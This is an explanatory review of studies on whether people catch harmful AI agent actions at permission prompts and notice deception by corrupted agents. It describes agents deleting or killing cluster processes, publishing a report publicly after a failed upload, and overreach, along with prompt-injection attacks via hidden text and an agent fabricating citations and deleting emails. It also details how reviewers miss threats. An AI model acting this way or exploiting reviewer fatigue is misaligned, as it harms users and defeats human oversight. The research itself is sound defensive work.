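# How often people catch dangerous actions by AI agents: evidence from simulated tasks

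## What a reviewer does, and how misses are measured

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to run commands, edit files, send email or buy things on a person's behalf. Some of these actions do irreversible damage, so many agents ask a person for permission before acting. People in the field call this arrangement a *human in the loop* and the person the *reviewer*. The job has quickly become common. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 31% of developers reported using agents, and a smaller follow-up from April 2026 in which 59% did.

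For human review to protect people and remain usable, reviewers must block an AI agent's harmful actions and approve the rest. Researchers have begun to test whether reviewers do this, mostly by planting harmful actions in simulated work and counting how many the reviewers approve.

### The approval step

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to free up disk space. The agent finds a large old folder and proposes the command `rm -rf ./archive`, which deletes the folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation. Before the command runs, a *permission prompt* shows it to the developer, perhaps with a line about its purpose, and lets the developer approve or block it. The command runs only if the developer approves. If the developer blocks it, the agent has to try something else or ask what to do.

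Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Let the Agent Do It?* that, to answer well, developers must assess both what an operation will do and whether it fits the task they delegated. They interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Here the developer has to know what the archive folder holds and whether the request to free up space covered it, and the text of the command doesn't settle either question.

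Approving actions is also a different job from reviewing code, though the same person often does both. Wu and colleagues note that a command can delete data and a file read can expose secrets without leaving any trace in the finished code. In their survey of 203 developers, 61% of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all generated code also said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. These answers are self-reported, but they suggest that careful code review is poor evidence of careful approval.

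Reviewers do not see everything an agent does. According to the AI company Anthropic, its coding agent Claude Code needs no approval to use a fixed list of tools that cannot modify anything, such as file reads and text searches. Users can also add rules that always allow certain actions. This spares the reviewer many pointless prompts, but it means an agent may already have read a password file by the time the reviewer sees the command that would send its contents elsewhere.

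### What counts as a threat

A *threat* is an agent's action that would cause harm if the reviewer approved it, whether it stems from an attacker, an error or the agent's own initiative. The plainest threats are destructive actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a long internal session in which the agent tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (units of running software in a computing cluster) and queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs. An automated check flagged the commands before they ran.

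Studies also include the theft of secrets, in which a command sends passwords, source code or personal data to someone who should not have them. Often an attacker has hidden instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads. Secrets can also leak without an attacker. In another of Anthropic's internal cases, an agent tried to upload a report to a company drive and, when the upload failed, published it on a public code-sharing site instead.

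*Overreach* is an action that goes beyond what the user asked for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. The day's stated goals required 11 of them. The other 7 were overreach, such as calling the airport when nobody had requested a call, or reading recent bank transactions to help with a trip budget. Actions like these can look helpful, which makes them harder to judge than a command that wipes a disk.

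Approval prompts are less suited to catching attacks that deceive the user. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) simulated workplaces in which an attacker had corrupted what the agent read, remembered or used as a tool. In one, a hidden note in a résumé skewed the agent's ranking of job candidates. In another, poisoned reference material led the agent to recommend a malicious software package. In such cases the harm comes from the user believing the agent's answer, and there may be no approval prompt where the user could block it. The study therefore measured whether participants reported noticing anything unusual, which is different from measuring the share of threats they blocked.

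### Four outcomes and four rates

Each reviewed action is either a threat or safe, and the reviewer either blocks it or approves it.

| | Reviewer blocks | Reviewer approves |
|---|---|---|
| **Threat** | Catch: no harm done | Miss: the harm happens |
| **Safe action** | False block: useful work stops | The work goes ahead |

The *catch rate* is the share of threats that the reviewer blocks, and the *miss rate* is the share the reviewer approves, so the two add up to 100%. The *false block rate* is the share of safe actions that the reviewer blocks. The *threat rate*, which psychologists call prevalence, is the share of all reviewed actions that are threats. Because the catch rate is a share of threats and the false block rate is a share of safe actions, a reviewer who faces 10 threats and 990 safe actions and blocks 5 of each has a catch rate of 50% and a false block rate of about 0.5%.

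These measures differ from the overall approval rate, which companies can most easily read from their logs. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. If threats are rare, users could approve about that share whether they catch every threat or none, because almost all prompts are for safe actions.

A reviewer can reach a 100% catch rate by blocking everything, so Yan reports both the share of overreach blocked and the share of required actions completed. On average, the 34 participants who had to approve or deny every action blocked 59.6% of overreach, and 94.1% of required actions were completed, which corresponds to a false block rate of 5.9%. These participants blocked overreach about ten times as often as they blocked required work.

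A miss rate depends on someone's decision about which actions are threats, and that decision is open to dispute. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a language model label 125 coding-agent actions while playing three reviewers with different temperaments. The "cautious" persona called 45 of them safe, and the "pragmatic" one called 87 safe. Agreement among the three was 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Language-model personas are a weak substitute for people, but a similar difficulty appears in Yan's human data. Of the 34 participants who decided on every action, 30 approved the unrequested call to the airport, while only 7 approved a public post announcing that the user was travelling. Approving either counts as a miss. Many of those 30 may have thought the call was a good idea, and it is hard to say they were wrong. A miss rate for overreach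 therefore partly measures disagreement with the researcher, much more than a miss rate for commands that destroy data does.

### Sensitivity and criterion

A reviewer can miss a threat because it looks just like a safe action, or because it looks somewhat suspicious and the reviewer approves it anyway. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates these two causes. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) write in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* that the theory applies wherever people must tell two types of stimuli apart, as a reviewer must with threats and safe actions.

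The theory models each action as producing some amount of suspicion in the reviewer. Threats produce more on average, but the amounts vary and the two bell curves overlap. The reviewer blocks whatever exceeds a certain level. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the two curves: how well the reviewer tells threats from safe actions. The *criterion*, written c, is the level at which suspicion turns into a block. With H for the catch rate and F for the false block rate, the formulas, as Forster, Stephani and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases*, give them, are:

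$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

The function z is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It converts a share into a number of standard deviations from the mean, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. If a reviewer blocks threats and safe actions equally often, d′ is 0 and the blocking is no better than chance. A criterion of 0 means that the miss rate equals the false block rate, and a positive criterion means that the reviewer leans towards approving. The psychological literature calls a positive criterion "conservative", whereas in security a conservative reviewer is one who blocks a lot.

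Here are three reviewers with invented numbers.

| Invented reviewer | Catch rate H | False block rate F | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 66% | 20% | 0.41 | −0.84 | 1.25 | 0.21 |
| B | 30% | 3.8% | −0.52 | −1.77 | 1.25 | 1.15 |
| C | 30% | 20% | −0.52 | −0.84 | 0.32 | 0.68 |

B catches less than half as many threats as A because B is less willing to block, but B distinguishes threats from safe actions just as well. C catches exactly as many threats as B but can barely tell them from safe actions. Suppose that A's catch rate falls from 66% to 30% over a month of approvals. A now performs like B, like C, or somewhere in between, and **we can't tell which without also knowing the false block rate.** The remedy depends on which it is. A reminder to be stricter might help someone like B catch more threats, though it would also lead to more false blocks, while someone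 like C needs better information about what the commands do.

The shift from A to B is familiar in baggage screening. When targets become rarer, screeners' hit rate and false alarm rate both fall. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes this as a change of criterion.

The best criterion depends on how common threats are and how much harm each kind of error does, so a reviewer who approves nearly everything, as B does, may be responding sensibly to a job in which nearly everything is safe. Among 1,000 actions, 10 of them threats, A misses 3.4 threats on average and blocks 198 safe actions, while B misses 7 and blocks about 38. Turan, in scoring an automated guard, counted letting through the most dangerous kind of action as 50 times as bad as a false alarm. With that weighting, A's errors total 368 and B's 388, which is close to a tie. If only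 one of the 1,000 actions is a threat, B does much better, with a total of 73 against A's 217. The ratio of 50 is an assumption, and a deleted production database would justify a much larger one.

The same formulas, applied to Yan's averages of 59.6% and 5.9%, give a d′ of roughly 1.8 and a criterion of roughly 0.7, so those participants discriminated fairly well and leaned towards approval. This is only an approximation, because it treats 34 people as one reviewer. The measures can't be calculated directly for a person who never blocks a safe action, because that person's F is zero and z(0) is minus infinity. Researchers handle this by making small corrections to the counts, as Forster and colleagues did. No correction helps much when each participant sees only one threat, because each person's catch rate can then only be 0% or 100%. Such a design measures the group's catch rate but gives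 very little information about any individual.

### Why the evidence comes from simulations

Records of ordinary use show what people approved, but nobody has marked which of those actions were harmful, so the number of missed threats is unknown. A leak that no one discovers looks the same in the log as a routine upload. Anthropic used a model to grade real sessions for serious harm, but only sessions that its safety monitoring had already flagged. Its count therefore leaves out any harm the monitoring missed. Real threats are also rare, so a study that waited for them would need a very large number of approvals. A researcher who recognised one in time would probably have to intervene before seeing whether the user approved it.

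In a simulation, the researcher plants the threat and so knows the right answer. The threat can also be fake. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, but approving it ran nothing harmful. But simulated tasks differ somewhat from ordinary work, and how much they differ depends on a few design choices.

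Studies differ in whether participants expect a threat. Anthropic's testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour was under study. Li and colleagues encouraged participants to focus naturally on the task and asked only afterwards whether they had noticed anything unusual, although every participant saw at least a general notice about risk. Phishing studies often warn participants. The email test in *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age*, for example, began by telling people that some of the messages were phishing. People who have been warned look for threats, which most people don't do on a normal working day. Yan's study falls somewhere in between, because participants first answered questions about their preferences on spending, deleting, publishing and private data, which may have put them on their guard.

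Studies also differ widely in how common they make threats. The phishing task in *It's the deceiver and the receiver* used 20 phishing emails and 20 genuine ones, a threat rate of 50%. In Yan's study, 7 of the 18 actions were threats, or 39%. Anthropic planted one threat per session, and when it came after 50 or more other prompts, the threat rate up to that point was below 2%. Nobody knows the rate for agents in everyday use. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts real targets at well below 1% in cancer screening and airport baggage checks. A catch rate measured when 39% of actions are threats may not carry over to a job where threats are a hundred times rarer.

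Participants in these studies had far less to lose from a mistake than a developer approving actions on a live database. Anthropic's testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so an approval could not damage their own projects. Yan paid participants a flat $10, and Li and colleagues paid by the hour. Incentives can change what people find. In the visual search experiments of *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, participants detected rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards differed between targets than when all earned the same reward. When rarity and reward had opposing effects, though, the effect of rarity was stronger.

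## How many dangerous commands reviewers approve in coding experiments

Two sets of results on how people answer a coding agent's permission prompts came out in August 2026. People blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands in an experiment by Anthropic and about 66% in a browser game on the software blog Scale X. Both data sets are far too large for chance to explain the gap, so it must come from differences in how the tests worked and who took them. There are few other results to compare them with because, as Wu and colleagues note, most research on permission prompts has taken place outside software development.

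### One planted command per tester

A research vendor recruited 1,053 testers for Anthropic, without telling them which behaviour was under study. Each tester saw one clearly dangerous command partway through a session in a purpose-built coding environment, and the vendor recorded whether they approved it.

Of the 1,053 testers, 143 blocked the command and 910 approved it. (Anthropic's automated reviewer, called auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.) The usual 95% interval for a proportion is

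$$0.136 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.136 \times 0.864}{1053}} \approx 0.136 \pm 0.021$$

or about 11.5% to 15.7%. This allows only for the luck of which testers the vendor happened to recruit. It doesn't allow for anything in the set-up that pushed all of them towards approving.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one such command, so these figures compare different people, and Anthropic doesn't report whether they were randomly assigned to see it early or late. If they weren't, the late group might contain more people who approve quickly, since they reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. Anthropic also doesn't report the group sizes. If the late group had 100 testers, the 95% interval for its 5% rate would be roughly 2% to 11%. That would still be below 17%, so I expect some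 real difference between the groups, but its cause is less certain.

**This decline in blocking during a session can explain only a small part of the 86% miss rate.** Even early in a session, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. If everyone had blocked at the early rate of 17%, about 179 testers would have caught the command instead of 143, and misses would have dropped from 910 to about 874. The decline could explain more if "early", which Anthropic doesn't define, already includes many prompts. Testers may have carried over a habit of approving prompts from their ordinary work, or they may never have seen a reason to look closely.

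### How far to trust the 13.6%

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the experiment in the post that announced auto mode as the default, so a low human catch rate helps its case for auto mode. The post has not been peer reviewed, and it omits several things a referee would ask for, including the dangerous commands and the instructions that testers received. Anthropic itself described the commands as "clearly dangerous". The choice of commands can greatly affect the catch rate, as the results of the game show.

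The post also gives no false block rate for the testers, so nobody can calculate their sensitivity or criterion. The table shows how much both depend on that rate. The 3% in the middle row is the share of permission prompts that ordinary Claude Code users reject, and the other two false block rates are hypothetical.

| Assumed false block rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|
| 13.6% | 0 | 1.1 |
| 3% | 0.8 | 1.5 |
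| 0.5% | 1.5 | 1.8 |

The testers in the first row block commands at random. Those in the last row can tell threats from safe commands moderately well, but they block a command only when they are very suspicious. A warning might help the testers in the last row a lot, but it would do little for those in the first.

Some testers may also have recognised the command as dangerous and approved it anyway. They were there to get through a coding study, nothing in the environment belonged to them, and the command could at worst wreck a disposable workspace. Anyone who saw little reason to stop was right, because nothing harmful ran. The post doesn't mention asking testers afterwards whether they had noticed the command, so we can't tell how many overlooked it and how many didn't care. If many didn't care, 13.6% understates how often the same people would catch such a command on their own machines.

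The difference between early and late prompts is some evidence against this explanation. A tester can believe from the first prompt that the workspace is disposable, and that belief alone would produce a low but steady catch rate. But the belief could also grow stronger as the tester approves more commands without causing harm.

It isn't clear how much the testers knew about shell commands. The text of the post calls them "paid professional testers", but the caption of its chart, which Willison (2026) reproduces on his software blog, calls them "paid developers". Most developers should recognise a destructive shell command, but some professional testers would not. The testers may also differ from the people who answer these prompts every day. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and users who keep the prompts on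 may be more careful than average.

Anthropic has partial answers to these objections. It describes keeping testers unaware of the measured behaviour as standard blind-study design. It also cites data from real sessions. Among those its safety monitoring had flagged, the ones with manual approval more often contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Anthropic still recommends that users check the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. That advice depends on people doing much better than 13.6% when they know a lot is at stake, which is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

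Willison fully accepts that asking people to confirm every few steps won't produce safe behaviour, but he wanted more independent confirmation of the post's other main claim, that auto mode stops attacks hidden in the material an agent reads. It would be reasonable to ask for the same confirmation of the experiment with people.

### The Scale X game

The game gives each player 60 seconds to approve or deny commands from an imaginary coding agent. Wirbelwind (2026) introduced it in May in *Continue?* on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. The accompanying blog post, scalex.dev's *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?*, called the player "the last line of defense" and invited readers to find out their score. So players knew that some commands were dangerous and that they were supposed to spot them.

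*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, published by scalex.dev in August, covers over 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions, with about ten decisions per play and six seconds per decision. About 34% of the commands were threats. The mean catch rate was 66.3%, so players missed an average of 33.7% of the threats, which is close to the share of commands that were threats only by coincidence.

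Miss rates varied a lot with the kind of command.

| Category | Examples | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Obviously destructive | Deleting the whole disk; opening every file to every user | 11.7% |
| Persistent changes | Planting a scheduled task; hijacking the settings of the version-control tool Git | 23.8% |
| Exfiltration or code execution | Sending data to an unknown server; installing a malicious package with a name close to a popular one | 33.4% |
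| Scope violations | Reading files of cloud credentials outside the project | 35.0% |

The overall miss rate is surprisingly close to that of the worst category. An average over all threats would be that high only if the game rarely showed the two easier categories. More likely, the overall catch rate of 66.3% weights each play equally, while the category figures weight each decision equally. Every error froze the game for a couple of seconds, so players who made many errors made fewer decisions and would count for less in the category figures. If so, players approved somewhat less than a third of all threats.

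Players most often missed the threat `npm run analyze`, which 64.7% of them approved. npm is the standard package manager for JavaScript, and `npm run` starts the project script whose name follows it. In the game, the "analyze" script produced a report on the project's code and sent it to an outside server. Players could see the script's text in the agent's log, just above the prompt. Two similar threats, `npm run setup` and `npm run deploy`, had miss rates of 48.0% and 44.9%. Together, the three had a miss rate of 52.5% over 9,482 decisions, compared with 28.4% for all other exfiltration attacks.

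scalex.dev suggests that players weren't reading the log closely. That is probably part of it, with six seconds per decision. But some may have read the script and taken the outside server for an ordinary analytics service, and the game had no way to tell them apart.

Players also blocked a lot of safe work. The blog singles out three safe commands:

- `npm config set registry https://npm.internal`, which makes npm fetch packages from a company's own server (blocked 59% of the time)
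- `rm -rf dist/`, which clears out old build files (45%)
- `kill $(lsof -t -i:3000)`, which stops whatever program is using a particular network port (43%)

Players blocked each of these more often than they blocked the malicious `npm run analyze`, which they stopped only 35.3% of the time.

Players caught 88.3% of the obviously destructive commands but also blocked the safe command `rm -rf dist/` 45% of the time. Because the safe command looks much like the dangerous ones, these rates allow a rough estimate of sensitivity, with d′ at about 1.3 and the criterion at about −0.5. This suggests that players told dangerous deletion commands from safe ones moderately well and leaned towards blocking. The estimate treats thousands of players as one reviewer and uses one of the safe commands they found hardest, so it doesn't represent the game as a whole. scalex.dev doesn't give an overall false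 block rate.

#### Perfect scores and reckless ones

Players caught every threat in 35.2% of plays. In 20.8% of plays, they did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands. In the remaining 14.4%, they caught every threat but blocked a larger share of safe commands. Players approved every prompt in 7% of plays. In 32.9% of plays, the final score was negative because penalties outweighed the points for correct decisions.

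Many of the players who caught every threat in this game may have been no better than average. Each play had ten commands, a third of them threats, so a typical player saw three or four threats. Someone who catches each threat with a probability of two in three will catch three in a row about 30% of the time.

It is also unclear whether the 7% who approved everything were trying to catch dangerous commands. One player on Hacker News described denying every request to see what would happen, then approving every request as fast as possible. Plays like these reflect curiosity more than oversight. Excluding the 7% would raise the mean catch rate to about 71%, and then excluding the players who denied everything would lower it by an unknown amount.

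#### The rise in misses near the end

To check whether players got worse as they went on, scalex.dev grouped plays of the game by how many commands the player had completed, leaving out players who blocked everything. In every group, the miss rate fell over the first few commands and rose again towards the end. scalex.dev interprets the rise as a sign of fatigue, but adds that players may have rushed to fit in a few more commands before time ran out.

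The penalty could produce part of the climb without anyone tiring or rushing. After a miss the game freezes, so there is a longer gap before the next decision, and the clock is more likely to run out during a long gap than a short one. The last decision of a play is therefore more likely than others to be an error. Suppose players always miss 30% of threats, and that the next decision comes 5 seconds after a catch and 8 seconds after a miss. If the clock runs out at an arbitrary moment, the share of final threats that players missed is about

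$$\frac{0.3 \times 8}{0.3 \times 8 + 0.7 \times 5} \approx 41\%$$

even though nobody's attention has changed. The timings are invented, and this effect is confined to the very last decision, so it can't explain a climb that starts several commands earlier. Still, a game that lasts one minute is weak evidence about fatigue over a working day.

#### Doubtful labels and unusual players

Players on Hacker News argued over which commands were really dangerous. The most divisive was `cat ~/.zshrc`, which prints a settings file that the command line loads when it starts. The game counted it as a threat because some people keep passwords in that file, and 45.9% of players approved it. Several developers objected that they keep no secrets there, and one publishes the file. Others defended rejecting commands that the game counted as safe. For instance, a command that stops whatever is using a network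 port could also close a browser that has a page open through that port.

At least one command's label was also in doubt. One player had rejected the command that changes where npm gets its packages, because the new address might lead outside the company and company policy would normally have set the right one already. Wirbelwind replied that the address shouldn't work publicly, but agreed that people should be wary of such a change while an agent is reworking a project. He promised to move the command to the category of persistent changes, which would make it a threat. The August results still list it among the safe commands that players blocked too often. Players blocked it in 59% of decisions, and those decisions should count as catches if the command is a threat.

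In the August post, scalex.dev agrees that several prompts were ambiguous but says this supports the argument, because developers also have to make security judgements on real prompts without all the relevant information. I think this is a fair defence of the game as a demonstration, but it defends the 66.3% less well, because some of the "misses" it counts were reasonable decisions by people who keep their secrets elsewhere.

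The players were also an unusual sample. They chose to play, presumably because the subject interested them, and they could play again after learning which commands were traps, so the 40,000 plays come from fewer than 40,000 people. One commenter who had never used a coding agent on programming projects scored −187, and another complained that nobody could play properly without knowing JavaScript tools. The scoring changed after launch because early players could earn the title of "security-conscious engineer" by denying every command. Some people also sent fake scores directly to the server, including one for 465 commands in 60 seconds. scalex.dev mentions these as a joke and doesn't report whether the totals include them.

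Comparisons within the game still have some value despite these problems. The same players, under the same time limit, missed three times as many scope violations as obviously destructive commands, and replays or invented scores seem unlikely to explain that difference. The overall catch rate is much more vulnerable to these problems.

### Why the catch rates differ so much

| | Anthropic's experiment | Scale X game |
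|---|---|---|
| Warning | Testers didn't know what the study measured | Players knew to look for threats |
| Threats | One per session | About 34% of commands |
| Task | Coding, with prompts along the way | Judging commands and nothing else |
| Length | Sometimes more than 50 prompts | 60 seconds, about 10 commands |
| After a miss | Nothing harmful ran | Penalty and a short freeze |
| Participants | Paid testers | Volunteers, who could replay |
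| Commands | "Clearly dangerous" | From obvious to well disguised |
| Catch rate | 13.6% | 66.3% |

The gap is probably larger than the last two rows of the table suggest. Anthropic's commands were clearly dangerous, so the closest match in the game is the category of obviously destructive commands, of which players caught 88.3%. If the two sets of commands were alike, that rate should be compared with the 14% caught in Anthropic's experiment. Players also had only about six seconds per decision, which should have lowered their catch rate, so whatever helped them must have more than offset the time pressure.

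Knowledge alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large. Some of the testers may have known little about shell commands, but for that to account for everything, most of them would have had to find a clearly dangerous command unremarkable even when they read it with care. It seems more likely that many never read it with care. The game's players were looking for threats, met one every few seconds and learned at once when they had let one through. Anthropic's testers had a coding session to get through and, as far as they knew, no reason to expect a threat at all. (How strongly the rarity of threats affects detection is a question that psychologists have studied for years in other settings.)

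Yan's experiment with a simulated assistant fits this pattern. Threats were also common there, participants only had to judge the actions, and those who decided on every action caught 59.6% of the overreach. That is close to the game's figure, although the people and the kind of threat were quite different. But the three studies differ in too many ways to show which feature matters most.

To measure how much the warning, the threat rate, the task and the sample each contribute to the gap, a researcher would have to give the same commands to similar people and change one thing at a time, for example by warning half of them or by planting one threat in some sessions and ten in others. Neither Anthropic nor the game's author did this, and no known study has done it with coding commands.

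Ordinary work with an agent is more like Anthropic's experiment than like the game. Several players made this point in May, before Anthropic had published its results. One wrote that about 99% of commands should be harmless, and that people don't get fatigued when half of what they see is dangerous. Another proposed a more realistic version in which a sudden request to publish a package follows a long run of requests to edit files, which is close to what Anthropic's testers faced. The game's author concedes that its threat rate is unrealistic but defends the time pressure, because developers are also under pressure to ship quickly. When Anthropic's results appeared, scalex.dev welcomed them as confirmation that people who must approve everything get fatigued and miss threats.

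For a developer who isn't expecting trouble, 13.6% is probably a better estimate than 66.3%. It may well be too low for someone whose own files are at risk, a case neither study measured.

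## Whether users notice that an agent is deceiving them

In both coding experiments, the dangerous command appeared in a prompt and ran only if someone approved it. When an agent deceives its user through the work it returns, there may be no such prompt, and the user can stop the harm only by noticing that something is wrong.

Li and colleagues used a platform they named HAT-Lab (Human-Agent Trust Laboratory) to test how often people notice that an agent is deceiving them. They define *agent-mediated deception* as an attack that works through a corrupted agent.

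### Nine tasks, each with a corrupted agent

The 303 participants were recruited through Prolific, a website for finding people to take part in paid studies. Of these, 87% used language models frequently or every day, and 39% worked in IT or other technical jobs. Each participant did three of the nine tasks, and every task contained an attack. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. In trials before the study, the attacks on it worked 98.9% of the time, so nearly every participant worked with an agent that was misleading them.

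The right-hand column below lists checks that should have exposed each deception. Li and colleagues did not rate their scenarios this way.

| The user's task | What the corrupted agent did | What could have given it away |
|---|---|---|
| Write cover letters | Spelled "University" the German way | The odd word in the letter |
| Choose a job candidate | Overrated one applicant | Reading the résumés |
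| Write a medical report | Gave a falsely high depression score | Adding up the patient's answers |
| Assess a candidate's code | Misjudged its quality | Reading the code |
| Answer a question with sources | Turned off its own web search and invented citations | Following the citations |
| Add a library to a software project | Recommended a malicious package | Looking up the package's name |
| Book a medical appointment and a flight | Mentioned the user's heart surgery to the airline | Reading the booking form |
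| Answer email | Sent personal details to the attacker, then deleted the exchange | Little, once the exchange was gone |
| Compare two ride services | Added $10 to one service's fare | Finding that fare elsewhere |

In the medical task, the participant asks the agent for a report based on a patient's answers to the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire with nine items worth 0 to 3 points each. A higher total means more severe symptoms. The form also contains hidden text that distorts the agent's calculation, so the agent returns a dangerously high score for a patient who is not severely depressed. The participant could catch the error by adding up the nine item scores, but if they accept the report, a wrong diagnosis goes on the record.

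Afterwards, participants answered a questionnaire about whether they had noticed "anything unusual or questionable" in the agent's output. The *risk perception rate* counts everyone who answered "yes" or "unsure". The *accurate identification rate* counts only those who also correctly described how the attack worked.

Among participants who saw only a general notice at the start, the perception rate was 8.6% and the identification rate was 2.7%. Before the tasks, 75.3% of all participants said they were confident they could spot problems in an AI system's output, and 75.9% said they checked such output often or always.

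Few participants noticed the attack in any scenario for which the paper gives a figure. With the general notice, 6.3% did so for the cover letters, 7.9% for the rides, 9.3% for the email and 9.8% for the web search. In the medical task the figure was 7.3%, although participants rated that attack the most serious, at 4.33 out of 5. Li and colleagues conclude that people know when a task is risky and still don't act more safely. The severity ratings don't fully support that conclusion, because in the published example questionnaire the severity question comes last and begins by revealing the attack. Participants who called an attack serious after hearing about it may not have been worried during the task.

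### What the 8.6% counts

The 8.6% figure is almost certainly a share of tasks, although the paper describes it as a share of participants. The paper's tables list 183 people in the group with the general notice, and no whole number of people out of 183 gives 8.6%, while 47 of their 549 tasks does. The paper also counts 85 of all 303 participants, including those who saw the stronger warnings, as having perceived an attack. This means **28% of participants reported something odd at least once in three tasks**, which is still a poor result but much better than 8.6% suggests.

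Counting "unsure" answers makes the measure generous. It also has no baseline, because every task contained an attack. Some people would presumably question an honest agent's work too, and without knowing how many, it is impossible to calculate how well participants could tell attacks from honest work. In the email scenario, the agent deleted the evidence, yet slightly more people reported something unusual than in the cover letter scenario, where the evidence was a misspelled word on the page. The difference of a couple of people is too small to mean much, but some of those who "perceived" the email attack may have been reacting to something else.

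The order of the questions could also have raised the count. If the other questionnaires follow the published example, participants learned of one attack before answering questions about the next task, which might have made that task seem suspicious in hindsight.

A participant could read the résumés, disagree with the agent's ranking and pick a better candidate without finding anything "unusual" about the ranking. The study would count that as a failure to perceive the attack, even though the attack had failed.

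The evidence available to users also varied a lot between tasks, so averaging the results treats different kinds of mistake as the same. Users could have caught the wrong depression score with a simple check. To catch the inflated fare, they would have had to look past a plausible comparison and find the price of the ride themselves, which would defeat the purpose of asking an agent.

### Task focus, confidence and expertise

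From participants' written comments, Li and colleagues drew six ways in which people fail to notice:

- Task-focused tunnelling: the job takes up all of the user's attention.
- Partial verification: the user checks the first few results and trusts the rest.
- Utility override: the agent is so useful that the user puts up with the risk.
- Transparency preference: the user takes a security warning as the sign of a well-guarded system.
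- Algorithmic adherence: the user assumes that an agent which performs well is also safe.
- Vigilance degradation: good experiences lead the user to check less.

The paper treats the first failure as the most basic and reports finding it in all users. One IT professional explained missing the risk alerts by saying, "I was more focused on solving problems." This fits with the finding that only 24% of those who received the general notice confirmed having seen it. The paper also argues that the failures reinforce one another, as users find the agent useful, then check it less, and finally surrender all judgement. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but the evidence for it consists of remarks by different people after a 40-minute session, and the paper doesn't count how many showed each pattern.

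People who began with high confidence perceived attacks in 8.0% of cases and people with low confidence in 8.9%, a difference well within what chance could produce. People who said beforehand that they often checked AI output also did no better than those who said they rarely did.

Participants who reported low trust in the agent's work during the task perceived 23.2% of attacks, compared with 7.0% for the rest. But noticing an attack may have lowered their trust, since they rated it in the same questionnaire that asked whether they had noticed anything odd. Trust measured before the tasks is better evidence of a cause, but the paper's analyses of it conflict. In one, people who perceived an attack had started out slightly less trusting (3.68 against 3.96 on a five-point scale). In another, there was no relation between initial trust and perception.

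Li and colleagues report that experts did worse than other users. With the general notice, IT and technical professionals perceived 6.8% of attacks and other users 9.6%. In the task with the malicious package, the professionals perceived none and the others 8.1%, and in the code assessment the figures were 9.1% and 13.5%. Li and colleagues' explanation is that experts use their skills to judge whether the agent's code or advice looks competent, but trust the process that produced it. For example, the recommendation to use the malicious package could be technically sensible in every respect except that the package came from an attacker, which a less experienced user might have discovered by looking it up.

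The explanation is plausible, but the evidence that experts do worse is weak. If participants were spread about evenly over the tasks, each coding scenario had some 20 professionals and 40 others, so the gap in each amounts to about three people. The overall difference is 2.8 points, with a rough 95% interval that runs from professionals doing 2 points better to more than 7 points worse. Professionals also did slightly worse under both of the stronger warnings, which is some evidence of a real difference. A safer conclusion is that **technical expertise gave no visible protection**, even in tasks that drew on it.

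### Warnings and the cost of checking

Li and colleagues compared three kinds of warning. One group saw a general notice once, at the start. A second saw a small reminder beside every answer from the agent. When the agent produced suspicious output, a third group had to acknowledge a warning dialog before continuing.

| Warning | Attacks perceived |
|---|---|
| Notice at the start | 8.6% |
| Reminder with each answer | 20.0% |
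| Interrupting alert | 25.0% |

The last figure is discouraging in its own way. Even with an alert for suspicious output, participants reported nothing unusual in three quarters of the tasks. The alert did more than make people suspicious in general, though. Correct identification seems to have risen from 2.7% to 17.2%. (The paper calls these two figures perception rates where it compares the warnings, but its introduction and conclusion give 2.7% as the share who correctly identified the attacks.)

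It is harder to judge whether the comparison was fair, because the paper reports conflicting group sizes. The text describes random assignment to groups of 101, 103 and 99 people, while the tables show groups of 183, 60 and 60. Only the sizes in the tables fit the paper's overall perception rate of 14.1%. The paper doesn't explain why one group would be about three times the size of the others.

The interrupting alert helped much more in some tasks than in others. It raised perception from 6.3% to 40% for the cover letters and from 9.8% to 50% for the web search, but only to 15% for the rides and the email. Li and colleagues attribute this to the effort of checking. Users can reread a letter in a minute, but checking an itinerary or the origin of an email takes more work, and many guess instead. The study didn't measure how long any check took, and with 60 people spread over nine scenarios,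 the four rates with the alert represent about eight, ten, three and three people. The pattern still makes sense, because an alert can direct users' attention to a problem without giving them the evidence to confirm it.

Expecting deception helps users less when they can't see the evidence of it. No group in HAT-Lab knew beforehand that an attacker had corrupted the agent, so the study doesn't show how well people do when they are actively searching for deception. Players of the browser game knew to look for threats and caught 66.3% of them, which suggests that expecting trouble helps a lot when the evidence is in view. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny agents' requests, half of which were harmful. Participants approved 55.0% of the harmful requests when they saw only a short description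 of each, and 32.5% when they could also see what the user had forbidden and what the agent had done so far.

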